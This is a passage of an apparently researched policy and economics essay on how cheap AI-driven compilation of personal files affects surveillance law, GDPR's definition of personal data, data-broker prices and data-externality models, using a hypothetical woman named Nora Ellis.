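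Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who compares a data purchase to paying a landlord $100 for a tenant's spare key and walking in. The comparison is persuasive only if the seller had no right to sell. A lease does not let a landlord sell the key, but a free app's terms may well let the company sell a user's location. Gorsuch's approach in *Chatrie* has the same weakness. He treated the location history as Chatrie's own property, partly because Google had promised to protect it and let him edit or delete it. Nora probably has no such promise from the weather app.

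Kagan's reasoning helps Nora more. She named weather apps among those that rely on a phone's location, and wrote that people do not give up their privacy just by using their phones in ordinary ways. If that is right, it is hard to see why buying the data should make a difference. But she sometimes described the intrusion as police "demanding" the information and sometimes as "acquiring" it, so both sides will be able to quote her when a court considers a purchase. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* predicts years of arguments over which tracking technologies the ruling covers.

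Congress could settle the matter without waiting. Title II of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would bar federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. The bill would also extend Section 702 for four years. That surveillance law lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and in doing so they also collect some Americans' messages. A rival bill, the SAFE Act, would also end warrantless purchases. In a speech for the SAFE Act, published in the Congressional Record on GovInfo, a senator cited reports that the Department of Homeland Security had used bought data to track protesters in real time. Common Dreams (2026) reported that seven Republican senators joined almost all the Democrats in June 2026 to block an extension of Section 702.

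Language models increase the threat to privacy because they can help agencies make sense of the records they buy. This was part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reported that the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in February that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A ban on unlawful surveillance would not address that concern because agencies regard the purchases as lawful.

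The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and that a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Neither case addressed whether the government may compile files from data it has bought.

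The government can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a contractor, should decide what the military does within the law. That argument would be stronger if lawmakers or courts had decided about purchases. Anthropic's refusal also gives people like Nora only weak protection, because it raises an agency's costs only until the agency finds another supplier. Wen and Li's results suggest that models anyone can download would do much of the work.

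### Cost in the European definition of personal data

European data protection law applies only to personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, lists factors to consider, including the cost of identification, the time required and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about website visitors' internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice added that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

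The legal definition of personal data therefore depends on c, the cost of compiling, so more information counts as personal data when compiling becomes cheaper, even without new legislation. Suppose a company in Lyon had copied a migraine forum with the nicknames removed. A few years ago it could have argued that working out who wrote the posts would take disproportionate effort. It will find this harder to argue when an attempt costs between $1 and $4, even though most attempts on ordinary people would probably fail. Nobody can tell in advance which members an agent would identify, so the company cannot easily separate out their posts.

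In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice had to decide whose means of identifying people determine whether data are personal. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that collapsed in 2017. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

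The court held that a comment expressing its author's opinion relates to that author, but that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it, because a recipient may have no reasonable way of identifying the people. The agency had the key, and its duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so it should have told them. The distinction between the agency and Deloitte depended on the key, but a recipient may not need one if a shareholder's comment mentions her job, her town and how she came to buy the shares. Agents identified interviewees from roughly that kind of detail in Wen and Li's experiments.

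In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for a company that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another company that might later receive the data could. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators not to adopt the change, arguing that it goes beyond what the court decided and would narrow people's protection. The change can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both agree.

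For example, one company could collect phone locations without names, treat them as outside the law, and sell them to another company that knows whose phones they are. The effect of the change would depend on how regulators interpret "cannot identify". Many brokers could escape the law if regulators accept a company's word that it doesn't intend to match the data, but fewer could if regulators consider whether a rented language model could identify people from it for a few dollars.

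### Whether public information should be free to combine

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see nothing to protect. Anyone may lawfully read Nora's deed, her forum posts and the newspaper article that mentions her, so it is hard to say why reading all three should be wrong. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog find that companies that copy web pages automatically take the same view and act as if public data were free for the taking.

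One problem with this argument is that a file can contain facts that nobody published. Chen and colleagues' agent, for example, worked out one volunteer's weekly travel from the volunteer's posts. Solove and Hartzog give the example of Clearview AI, which copied more than three billion images from the web to build a facial recognition system. People had put those photographs online themselves, but no single photograph let a police officer put a name to a stranger's face.

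People also chose what to disclose when connecting it took a lot of work. When Nora mentioned her night shifts on the forum, a skilled person would have needed a day to make anything of them. This reply will weaken somewhat as people learn what models can do, since someone who posts in 2030 can hardly claim to be surprised. It will remain just as strong for her deed and divorce papers, because she had no choice about creating them.

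The sceptic has a stronger argument about the harm a ban would do. The *Reporters Committee* ruling kept a journalist from learning whether a defence contractor with alleged ties to a corrupt congressman had a criminal record. Historians, reporters and tenants who distrust their landlord all combine public records, often for good reasons, and cheap agents let them do what only a well-funded investigator could do before. Solove and Hartzog reject a ban on all scraping because it would cripple web search, research and journalism. They want the legal test to be whether a particular use serves the public interest.

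That question is harder to administer than a price, but the price never separated good uses from bad ones. At $300 a file, it shut out both a tenant who would gain $50 from checking on her landlord and an employer who would gain $20 from learning about Nora's migraines. At $3, both will go ahead.

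## What a record is worth when compiling is cheap

An employer who can compile a file on Nora Ellis for $3 still needs records to put in it. Her deed and forum posts are free, but the employer would have to buy records of her supermarket purchases and her phone's movements. The most a buyer will pay for those records depends on what it costs to turn them into something useful.

### The data set, the file and the record

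The total value of a data set is what its owner would lose if all of it disappeared. The value of a file is what one buyer gains from having the compiled information about one person. The marginal value of a record is how much it adds to what the buyer already knows or can infer.

The value of a whole collection of records can be very different from the value of any one record in it. A supermarket that uses two million customers' purchases to decide what to stock would lose a lot of money without them, but it would stock the same products if only Nora's purchases were missing. However, one purchase of migraine tablets might supply most of the value of Nora's file to an employer who wants to know whether she has a chronic illness. Dividing an industry's worth by the number of people it covers is therefore a poor guide to what any one person's records are worth. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite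 a projection that the data broker industry will be worth $462 billion by 2031, but we can't tell from that figure what anyone would pay for one more person's records.

The marginal values of several records may not add up to their total value either. Suppose a file on Nora is worth $10, but only if it contains both her phone's location history and the record showing whose phone it is. Removing either record makes the file worthless, so each has a marginal value of $10, and the two marginal values add up to $20. Now suppose a buyer has five records that each reveal which neighbourhood she lives in. The buyer could lose any one of them and still know the neighbourhood, so each has a marginal value of zero, even though the five together are useful. Economists call records that must be used together complements, and records that can replace each other substitutes.

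Large platforms benefit when one person's data can substitute for another's. Bonatti (2024), in *The Platform Dimension of Digital Privacy*, argues that a platform can get one more user's data for little compared with the value of its whole data set, partly because other users' data already reveal a good deal about her.

### When a record gains value and when it loses

Suppose a file is worth $10 to a buyer and costs $8 to compile. A record the file cannot do without is then worth up to $2, since the buyer would lose money at any higher price. If the cost of compiling falls to $1, the same record is worth up to $9, because the buyer can spend the savings on it.

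The language models that cut the cost of compiling are also good at guessing missing facts. Suppose a model can produce a file worth $9 from the other records, without the one for sale. The buyer would make $8 without that record and $9 with it, so it will pay at most $1.

More generally, let V be the value of the file with the record, U its value without the record, and c the cost of compiling. The most a buyer will pay for the record is

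max(V − c, 0) − max(U − c, 0)

The first term is what the buyer makes with the record, and the second is what it makes without. The zeros are there because nobody has to compile a file at a loss. With V fixed at $10, the formula gives these values:

| Value of the file without the record | Record's value if compiling costs $8 | Record's value if compiling costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | $9 |
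| $5 | $2 | $5 |
| $9 | $1 | $1 |
| $10 | $0 | $0 |

Cheaper compiling does not lower a record's value in any row. In the $9 row it makes no difference, since the buyer would compile a file with or without the record. Records lose value when inference improves, because better guesses raise the value of the file without them. A record that nothing could replace was worth $2 at the old cost. Once compiling costs $1, that record is worth more than $2 if a model can only produce a file worth less than $8 without it, and less than $2 if the model can produce one worth more than $8. The $8 threshold is the old cost of compiling. So where compiling used to cost nearly as much as a file was worth, almost any record that a model cannot guess well becomes more valuable.

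The largest gains come from files that nobody used to compile. The employer who would gain $20 from learning about Nora's illness had no use for any record about her when compiling a file cost $300. When compiling costs $3, a record that the file depends on is worth up to $17 to him.

Nora's income record should lose value, because brokers already estimate her income and a model that also reads her job title and forum posts can probably guess it better. A record of a visit to a neurology clinic should gain value, because it is much harder to guess from the habits of people like her. In general, prices fall for facts that are typical of someone's age, job and neighbourhood and rise for surprising ones. Many of the facts people most want to hide, such as an illness, an affair or an arrest, are surprising in this sense.

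The effect on identifiers is mixed. A phone's advertising ID was valuable because it let a program join tables without reading the records. A model can now often match records written in prose without an ID. A phone's location history contains no prose, but the phone spends most nights at the address on Nora's deed, so an agent that has both can work out whose phone it is. The deed has become more useful to the buyer, but the county still provides it for free.

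A record's value to a buyer therefore sets only an upper limit on its price. Copying a record costs almost nothing, so if three brokers hold the same one, competition should push its price towards zero however valuable it is, and the buyers keep the gain. A seller can charge close to the full value only if nobody else has the record. Nora's carmaker, her pharmacy and the company behind the weather app's location code are in that position, and falling compilation costs should help them most.

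People may also respond by making their records less informative. Bonatti points out that shoppers who expect a platform to use their data to set prices have a reason to behave differently, which biases what the platform learns. Nora could leave her loyalty card at home when she buys migraine tablets. Few people do this to get a better price, but more might if they thought a purchase could lose them a job.

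### Ready-made files

A broker that sells finished files has a different problem, because its customers can now compile the files themselves. A buyer won't pay more for a file than it would cost to compile an equally good one. In the $10 example, if all the records are free, a broker can charge up to $8 when compiling would cost the buyer $8, but only $1 when it would cost $1.

How much cheaper compiling hurts sellers depends on what they charge now. In Paleka and colleagues' test, agents cost far less than professional investigators, so investigators who mostly search public pages have a lot to lose. Brokers that sell long lists to marketers have much less to fear. In 2023, researchers bought lists of US military personnel for between 12 and 32 cents a person, while the agent that Chen and colleagues tested cost just under $3 a person.

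An agent's search and a broker's list are closer in cost for a buyer who wants many facts about each person. Chen and colleagues' agent found 96 facts per person on average, at about 3 cents each. If each row of a broker's list holds ten facts, the list costs between 1 and 3 cents a fact. An advertiser deciding who should get a car ad rarely needs 96 facts, but an insurer or landlord assessing one applicant might.

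Brokers can also use agents themselves and concentrate on selling data their customers cannot compile, such as location histories and purchases. They can sell continuing access too, as some already did before agents arrived. According to the security news site SC Media, brokers charged upwards of $75,000 or $100,000 a year for subscriptions or licences to data that included people's mental health conditions.

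### What brokers charged in 2023

Most of the prices below come from news reports on two Duke University studies. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel*, Sherman et al. (2023) searched 533 brokers' websites for words such as "veteran" and "active duty", then contacted 12 brokers and bought data from three. Kim (2023) adapted *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* from her undergraduate thesis on the sale of lists of people with depression, anxiety and similar conditions. Axios' *Study* (2023) covered the military data, and SC Media and Daily Dot covered the mental health data.

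| What was for sale | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 45,000 military personnel | $0.12 to $0.32 each | Axios |
| More than 1.5 million service members | As little as $0.01 each | Axios |
| Lists of people with mental health conditions | From $0.20 each | Daily Dot |
| The same kind of list, 435,780 records | $0.06 each, about $26,000 in all | Daily Dot |
| 5,000 aggregated counts from mental health records | $275 | SC Media |
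| A week of visits to Planned Parenthood clinics | $160 | Gueorguieva and colleagues |

When brokers quote a price per record, they usually mean a row about one person, which can hold several facts. In the mental health lists, a row could include a name, home address, email, ethnicity and income.

These prices hardly reflect how sensitive the information is. A list of people with depression started at 20 cents a person, in the middle of the range for military personnel. That makes sense if most buyers are marketers, who gain little from any one person, however much that person stands to lose. An employer who used the same list to screen applicants would gain far more from it but would pay the same price. Sellers could charge the employer more only if they knew its purpose, and SC Media reports that one broker offered its data for $2,500 with no apparent limits on its use.

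Brokers' checks on their customers added little to the cost of buying data. One broker told Sherman et al. that it worked only with verified companies, and the researchers dropped it. Another asked to verify their identity by phone but let them skip the check if they paid by wire transfer. The researchers later used a ".asia" web address and a server in Singapore to approach the three brokers that had sold to them and a fourth that dealt in location data. Three sold them data, and the researchers stopped dealing with the other because it wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

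The price per person falls steeply with volume, from 20 cents to 6 cents for the mental health lists and from at least 12 cents to 1 cent for the military ones. This is partly because copying another name costs the broker nothing. Another reason may be that a company that picks its best prospects first gains less from each name it adds.

These figures cannot show whether cheaper compilation has shifted prices as the example predicts, because they are single quotes for different lists, nearly all from 2023, before agents could do the searching and matching. A test would need prices for the same fields from the same sellers before and after 2026. If the argument is right, exclusive records that are hard to guess, such as pharmacy purchases, should have become more expensive relative to income estimates, and one-off reports on a single person compiled from public pages should have become cheaper.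 Prices for bulk lists might have barely changed.

### How the value of data changed up to 2022

The best series on the value of data comes from national accounting and covers more than personal data. In *The Missing Value of Data*, Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) treat data as whatever lets a company predict its own business better. They compared 12,525 annual revenue forecasts by listed American companies with the revenue the companies went on to earn, and estimated how accurately someone could have predicted that revenue from each company's past figures alone. They use the difference in accuracy to measure what the company's own data contributes, and the link between accuracy and profit to put a dollar value on that contribution.

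The typical company's own data removed 71% of the squared error left in forecasts based on past figures, which raised gross profit by about 1.4%. The inflow of new data roughly doubled between 2003 and 2022, but its value stayed at about $700 per employee a year, in 2002 dollars, except in unusual years such as 2020. Each unit of new data was worth less because the companies already knew more.

A company's forecast error is roughly 1/Ω, where Ω measures how much the company knows. Past figures give the typical company an Ω of 159, and its own data adds 404, which reduces the error from 0.0063 to 0.0018. If the company acquired the same amount of data again and none of it went out of date, the error would fall only to about 0.0010, an improvement roughly a sixth as large as the first.

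This is good evidence that extra data is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it, but it isn't direct evidence about Nora's purchases. The sample also ends in 2022, too early to show any effect from agents that compile files.

Bhutani and colleagues conclude that official statistics miss data worth about 1.5% of American GDP. In *Comment on “The Missing Value of Data”*, the economist John Fernald (2026) says he thinks this is three times too high. He points out that half of the figure comes from assuming that customers receive free or discounted goods worth as much as the data they hand over, and then counting that value a second time. Without the doubling, the estimate is 0.75%. He cuts this by about a third, an adjustment he admits is subjective, because the benchmark is out of date. Companies mostly issued their 2008 forecasts in the first quarter of that year, when public figures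 already showed a downturn, but the benchmark used only their 2007 revenue. The method therefore counts information that anyone could have read in the news as part of the value of companies' private data.

A study could easily make the same mistake with personal data. If it assumed that a buyer knew nothing else about Nora, it would overstate the value of her location history, because the buyer could have learned a good deal from her deed and her forum posts. Language models help buyers learn more from public sources, so estimates that ignore these models will overstate the value by more as the models improve.

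### Developers of generative AI as buyers

Thirty-two brokers on California's 2026 register reported supplying data to developers of generative AI during 2025. That is roughly one in eighteen, as Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) puts the number of registered firms at about 570.

The true number could well be higher. The law professor Daniel Ho, one of Gueorguieva's co-authors, says in Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) that the disclosures are "far from complete". CalPrivacy can fine a broker $200 for each day that an incorrect answer stays on the register, but some brokers may not know whether a customer counts as a developer of generative AI. CalPrivacy's hypothetical location broker also sells to a startup that says it is designing "the fastest chatbot on the market" and wants the data for a shopkeepers'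 tool. The regulator leaves brokers to work out whether that startup qualifies.

The register doesn't show prices, quantities, or what the developers wanted the data for, and a record's value depends heavily on its use. A company that trains a model on records wants variety and volume, so one person's records add almost nothing and only the whole set is worth much. A company whose agent looks people up needs a current record of the particular person a user asks about. Nora's record is like her groceries to the supermarket in the first case, but in the second it is a missing piece of a file, and its value rises as compiling gets cheaper. Training may also lower what anybody pays to look up a record, because a model trained on millions of brokers' records should be better at guessing the next one.

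### What people say their own data is worth

Researchers have tried to measure what people think a record is worth by offering them money. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separated two reasons people want to keep a fact private. An intrinsic preference is a dislike of others knowing the fact, whatever they do with it. An instrumental preference is a wish to avoid a specific loss, such as a higher price or a refused loan.

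Lin first collected participants' personal information in a survey, then asked whether they would share it with a company in return for payment, so she also knew the answers of people who refused. She varied both the payment and how much a participant stood to gain or lose from what the data revealed, which let her estimate the two preferences separately.

The average intrinsic value ranged from $0.14 to $2.37 for each demographic fact, but people differed widely, and those at the 95th percentile wanted between $2.19 and $5.08 a fact. A company that wanted a representative set of profiles would have to pay as much as $29.72 a person, because it would need to persuade the reluctant people too. A broker that charged 12 cents for a row would have to sell it about 250 times to cover that. Brokers can charge 12 cents because they rarely pay the people in their lists.

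The experiment also complicates George Stigler's point that lenders can assume the worst of a borrower who hides her credit history. People who stood to gain from revealing their income were more likely than others to refuse, apparently because they disliked sharing it for its own sake. Stigler's pattern did appear with people's plans to buy a product. Lin found that knowing who had refused improved a company's targeting only slightly, because the refusers differed so much from one another. A company that wants to know a fact about Nora would do better to infer it from other records than from her refusal to share it.

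Lin notes that an instrumental preference depends on how good the company's model is and what other data it holds. As compiling gets cheaper, Nora has more to lose by sharing a fact that nobody can guess, and less to gain by withholding one that a model can work out. Her intrinsic dislike of being known stays the same in both cases.

Lin cites Prince and Wallsten (2020) as evidence that people's choices also depend on who collects their data and how they use it. Resale seems to matter in particular. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, an experiment published in Management Science, participants took a personality test and then decided whether to sell their identifiable results to another, randomly chosen participant. When the experiment drew attention to the buyer's ability to profit by reselling the results, fewer people chose to sell, and those who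 did asked for more money. The study found that neither worry about more people seeing the results nor worry about the risks of third parties having them explained the change. Some participants may have thought it unfair for a stranger to make money from their personality, or felt that the results were still theirs.

Those participants needed a reminder that resale was possible. Ordinary customers mostly don't get one, so they probably accept less for their data than they would if they thought about where it was going. Their valuations are also easy to change. According to the same paper, Collis and colleagues (2021) found that people revised what they asked for after learning what their data sold for.

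Even a well-informed person would find it hard to price a record, because its value can change after she shares it. When Nora signed up for her loyalty card, no employer would have paid an investigator to study her purchases. The supermarket still has the records, and an agent can now do that work. Fernald calculates that the business data in his colleagues' study loses 75 to 80% of its value each year, but most of the facts in Nora's file go out of date much more slowly. Her date of birth and her relatives do not change, and a purchase of migraine tablets in 2019 still suggests that she has migraines now.

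## Data externalities: how one person's data exposes another

The supermarket could learn something about Nora Ellis even if she had never signed up for a loyalty card, because it has purchase records for thousands of people who live near her and work similar hours. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) describes a more troubling case. MIT students showed in 2009 that they could predict whether a man was gay from the sexuality of his Facebook friends, so openly gay men exposed friends who had not come out.

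Economists' models of these data externalities reach different conclusions about whether better inference raises or lowers the price of a person's own data. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much a buyer can learn about someone who shares nothing.

### Two colleagues and one buyer

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that wants to estimate one number about each of its users, such as how much she will spend on health care next year. Each user has data that gives a noisy reading of her own number, and the platform offers her a take-it-or-leave-it price for the data. The paper defines leaked information about a user as the amount by which the platform's average squared error in estimating her number falls, whether because of her own data or other users' data.

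Suppose the users are Nora and Ruth, a colleague on the same night shifts. Before the platform has any data, its average squared error about each of them is 1. Let r be the correlation between the two women's numbers, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Let s be the variance of the noise in each woman's data. If Ruth sells her data and Nora doesn't, the leaked information is

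about Ruth: 1/(1 + s)

about Nora: r²/(1 + s)

With r = 0.9 and s = 1, the platform gets rid of 50% of its error about Ruth and 40.5% of its error about Nora, who has sold nothing. If both women sell, the leaked information about each of them is

[(1 + s)(1 + r²) − 2r²] / [(1 + s)² − r²]

which comes to 62.7%. Nora's own data therefore adds only about 22 percentage points to what the platform could already work out from Ruth's.

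A user's privacy value, v, is what she loses from each unit of leaked information, on a scale where the platform gains 1. Someone with v = 3 loses $3 whenever the platform gains $1. The platform pays the lowest price she will accept, and that price covers only the loss she could have avoided by refusing:

price = v × (leaked information if she sells − leaked information if she refuses)

When both women sell, the price for each is:

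| Noise in the data | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.50v | 0.41v | 0.22v |
| s = 0.1 | 0.91v | 0.68v | 0.19v |

Prices fall from left to right because Ruth's data leaves Nora with less to protect, even though Nora dislikes exposure equally in every column. With v = 3 and s = 1, she would ask for 1.50 if nobody else's data revealed anything about her, but only 0.67 if r were 0.9.

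Acemoglu and colleagues use this result against the common argument that people who hand over their data for little or nothing must not care much about privacy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that even well-informed people can sell their data cheaply, because a buyer can already infer most of what any one person's data would reveal.

One woman's sale also lowers the price the other will accept. Suppose both women have v = 1, with r = 0.9 and s = 1. At any price between 0.22 and 0.50, each woman gains from selling only if the other sells too. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers, so it pays each woman 0.22. If the women expected each other to refuse, the platform would have to pay one of them 0.50, after which the other would accept 0.22.

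### When a sale does more harm than good

Now suppose Ruth hardly minds exposure (v = 0.5) and Nora minds it a great deal (v = 3), with r = 0.9 and s = 1 as before. The platform buys Ruth's data for 0.25, which exactly makes up for her loss of privacy. It learns 0.5 about Ruth and 0.405 about Nora, so it gains 0.655 after paying Ruth. Nora loses 3 × 0.405, or about 1.22, and is paid nothing. Total surplus, the sum of everyone's gains and losses, is about −0.56. Without the purchase, all three would have had zero, so closing the market would be an improvement in this example.

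The platform doesn't buy Nora's data too, because it would cost 0.67 and bring in less than 0.49, even counting the lower price it could then pay Ruth. If Nora's privacy value were 2, the platform would buy from both women. Nora would receive 0.44 and lose 1.25 in privacy. Refusing would leave her no better off, because she would still lose 0.81 from the sale of Ruth's data. Total surplus would be about −0.31, even though both women had agreed to sell.

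These totals count the platform's gain as a benefit to society. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the results would look worse if that gain came at the expense of other businesses.

The harm depends on some people valuing their privacy more than the platform values their information, and on their data being correlated with someone else's. If nobody values privacy that highly, the platform gets the data too cheaply, but selling it is still efficient. Lin found in an experiment that the people who cared most about their data often valued it more highly than the firm did. She did not set out to test whether those people resemble the ones who sell cheaply.

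People who sell their data may not need to resemble the people they expose very much. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, ten people who value their privacy at v = 0.9 sell their data, and ten others value privacy more. The correlation between people in the same group is 0.05. Their formulas imply that if the cautious group has v = 5, total surplus turns negative once the correlation between the groups passes about 0.06. Each seller reveals very little about any one cautious person, but the platform can combine the data from all ten sellers.

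Adding a second platform does not solve the problem. Some users may choose a platform because fewer people like them are on it. This limits what the platform can learn about them, but it also splits up a service that works better with everyone on it. Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxes or a trusted intermediary that removes the correlations between users' data before the platform sees it.

### Putting cheaper AI into the model

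This model has no compilation cost, so the platform pays nothing to use all the data it has bought. Acemoglu and colleagues fix the noise at s = 1, so the prices above for s = 0.1 extend their work. Applying the model to language models requires interpreting what language models change.

Falling compilation costs can be interpreted as a reduction in noise, because firms can extract more from the same purchases or posts. In the two-person case, less noise makes Nora's own record more revealing, which raises the price, but it also makes Ruth's data reveal more about Nora, which lowers the price because Nora's own data then adds less. Cutting the noise s from 1 to 0.1 raises the price from 0.41v to 0.68v at a correlation of r = 0.5, but lowers it from 0.22v to 0.19v at r = 0.9. The two effects balance at a correlation of about 0.87.

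Another interpretation is that language models find more similarities between people, which raises the correlation a buyer can use and so lowers the price at any level of noise.

A real buyer has data on far more than one other person. Suppose the other sellers all have a correlation of 0.5 with Nora and with one another, and s = 1. The price of Nora's data falls from 0.41v with one other seller to 0.23v with ten and 0.17v with a hundred. Beyond that it hardly falls further, because other people's data can reveal only what Nora has in common with them.

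The effect of noise also depends on the number of sellers. A buyer with data on a hundred people has already averaged out most of the errors, so cleaner data adds little to what the buyer knows about the traits they share with Nora, but it still makes her own record more precise. With a hundred other sellers and r = 0.9, cutting s from 1 to 0.1 raises the price from 0.01v to 0.05v. The model therefore predicts higher prices in a large market if language models mostly clean up data, and lower prices if they mostly find new connections between people.

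The fall in compilation costs may act most like an increase in the number of people selling their data. Once a buyer can afford to read every old forum post, Nora is affected much as if everyone who had ever posted had just sold their data. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when more people share their data, the price of anyone else's data falls or stays the same.

### Consent with full knowledge

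Helping people understand all this may not solve the problem. Choi and colleagues assumed that people already do, and still found that a company can collect too much data.

In one model, a single company offers an online service and earns money from its users' data. Each user loses some privacy, and loses more as the number of users grows, because the company learns more from a larger group. People who don't use the service also lose some privacy, because the company can infer things about them from its users' data.

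Suppose that people's enjoyment of the service is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the company earns 1 from each user's data. Each user's privacy loss is twice the share of the population that has joined, and each non-user's loss equals that share. The company makes the most money by giving the service away, and half the population joins. Someone whose enjoyment is 0.8 then loses 1 in privacy and ends up at −0.2. She is still better off joining, because she would end up at −0.5 if she stayed away.

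Everyone in this example would be better off without the service, except the company and the keenest user, who breaks even. Total welfare would be highest if a third of the population joined. The company, a monopolist, serves more people than that, whereas monopolists normally serve too few because they charge too much. The difference arises because each new user harms those who refuse, which makes refusing less attractive. A clearer privacy notice would not change the outcome, since everyone already knows the consequences.

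Choi and colleagues also use this mechanism to explain why data brokers matter. A small website learns too little from its own visitors to make collecting their data worthwhile. Once a broker offers to buy data from many such sites and pool it, each site has a reason to collect it.

The weakness of their model is that they assume its central effect, the harm to non-users, rather than deriving it from statistical relationships between people, as Acemoglu and colleagues do. The model therefore cannot predict how large the harm is or how better inference would change it.

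### When other people's data helps

Other people's data can also help Nora. Drivers who share their location tell Waze where the traffic is, and past searches improve Google's results for everyone. In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) built a model in which other people's data can help or harm a consumer. An intermediary buys data from consumers, sells it to a company that sets prices, and passes information back to the consumers, who may be unsure how much they would like the product.

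The result depends on what consumers already know. If Nora knows exactly what the product is worth to her, she learns nothing from other people's data, and the data can only help the seller choose a price. At the extreme, where the seller learns her value exactly, the seller gains 0.25 and she loses 0.375, on a scale where the variance of people's values is 1. If she starts with no idea whether she would like the product, and she and the seller both find out from the pooled data, the seller again gains 0.25 but she also gains 0.125. Bergemann and colleagues therefore find that a market can produce too little data sharing as well as too much.

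The intermediary's profits are a poor guide to which of these is happening. It can buy data most cheaply when consumers are very similar, because one person's refusal would make little difference to what it learns. But similar consumers who know their own tastes also have the least to gain from sharing. Bonatti notes that the payments compensate each person for the harm her decision does to her, but not for the harm it does to others.

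Bergemann and colleagues find a limit on exposure. If consumers look alike to the intermediary beforehand, it removes their identities whenever personalised pricing would reduce total surplus. To reveal Nora's exact value, it would have to pay her the 0.375 she loses, but the seller would pay only 0.25 for the information. It instead sells facts about the whole market, which it can get for almost nothing. This protects people only if the intermediary has to pay them for their data. Data brokers rarely do, so they lack this reason to sell only market-wide facts.

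The same disclosure can benefit some people and harm others. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models a firm that passes data about its customers to another seller. In Sun's example, an insurer charges 3 if it thinks the chance that a customer would pay that much is more than one in three, and otherwise charges 1. Suppose it puts Nora's chance at 30%. A retailer then reveals something about a similar customer, the insurer raises its estimate for Nora to 35%, and her quote rises from 1 to 3. The same data might lower the insurer's estimate for another customer and cut her quote from 3 to 1. Many people's estimates would change without crossing the threshold, so their prices would stay the same.

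Sun's externality disappears under perfect competition, because competing insurers would charge what the policy costs them, regardless of what they believed a customer might pay. Competition does not remove the other harms in these models, such as Nora's dislike of being known.

### Why better inference can make data more expensive

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, other people's data can replace part of Nora's. Sometimes a buyer needs both. Suppose an employer wants to know whether Nora has an illness that keeps her at home, and her phone shows that she stayed in for four days in July. He can infer little from this if there was a heatwave. Location data from other people's phones might show that most of Sacramento stayed in for three of those days, which makes the fourth more informative about Nora. He would learn nothing about her health from their data without hers.

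Bergemann and colleagues describe data in which people's characteristics are unrelated but a shared event distorts everyone's readings. Suppose the shared distortion has the same variance as the characteristic. Nora's data alone then removes half of the buyer's error about her, and combined with enough data on other people, it removes all of it. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' pricing rule, the price of her data rises from 0.5v to v once enough other people have shared theirs.

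*Digital Hermits* (Miklos-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) models a similar relationship. Each customer has a sensitive fact and a harmless one, such as her sexual orientation and her favourite flower. Customers arrive one at a time, and each can share nothing, only the harmless fact, or both. The firm uses the data from customers who share both to learn how the two facts are related. Let L be the proportion by which knowing the harmless fact reduces the firm's error about the sensitive one. L starts at 0 and rises as more customers share both facts.

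A customer with privacy value v wants at least v × L for the harmless fact and a further v × (1 − L) for the sensitive one, so as L rises, the harmless fact becomes more expensive and the sensitive fact cheaper. The results below come from the formulas of Miklos-Thal and colleagues for a firm that considers only its current customer. Privacy values are spread evenly between 0 and 6, and learning either fact exactly is worth 1 to the firm.

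| L | Price of harmless fact | Price of sensitive fact | Share nothing | Share harmless fact only | Share both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 81% | 10% | 8% |

In a model by Miklos-Thal and colleagues, everyone at first gives a firm a harmless fact about themselves for nothing. Once the firm can use that fact to predict a sensitive one, most people become "digital hermits", who refuse to share anything even though the firm now offers a good price.

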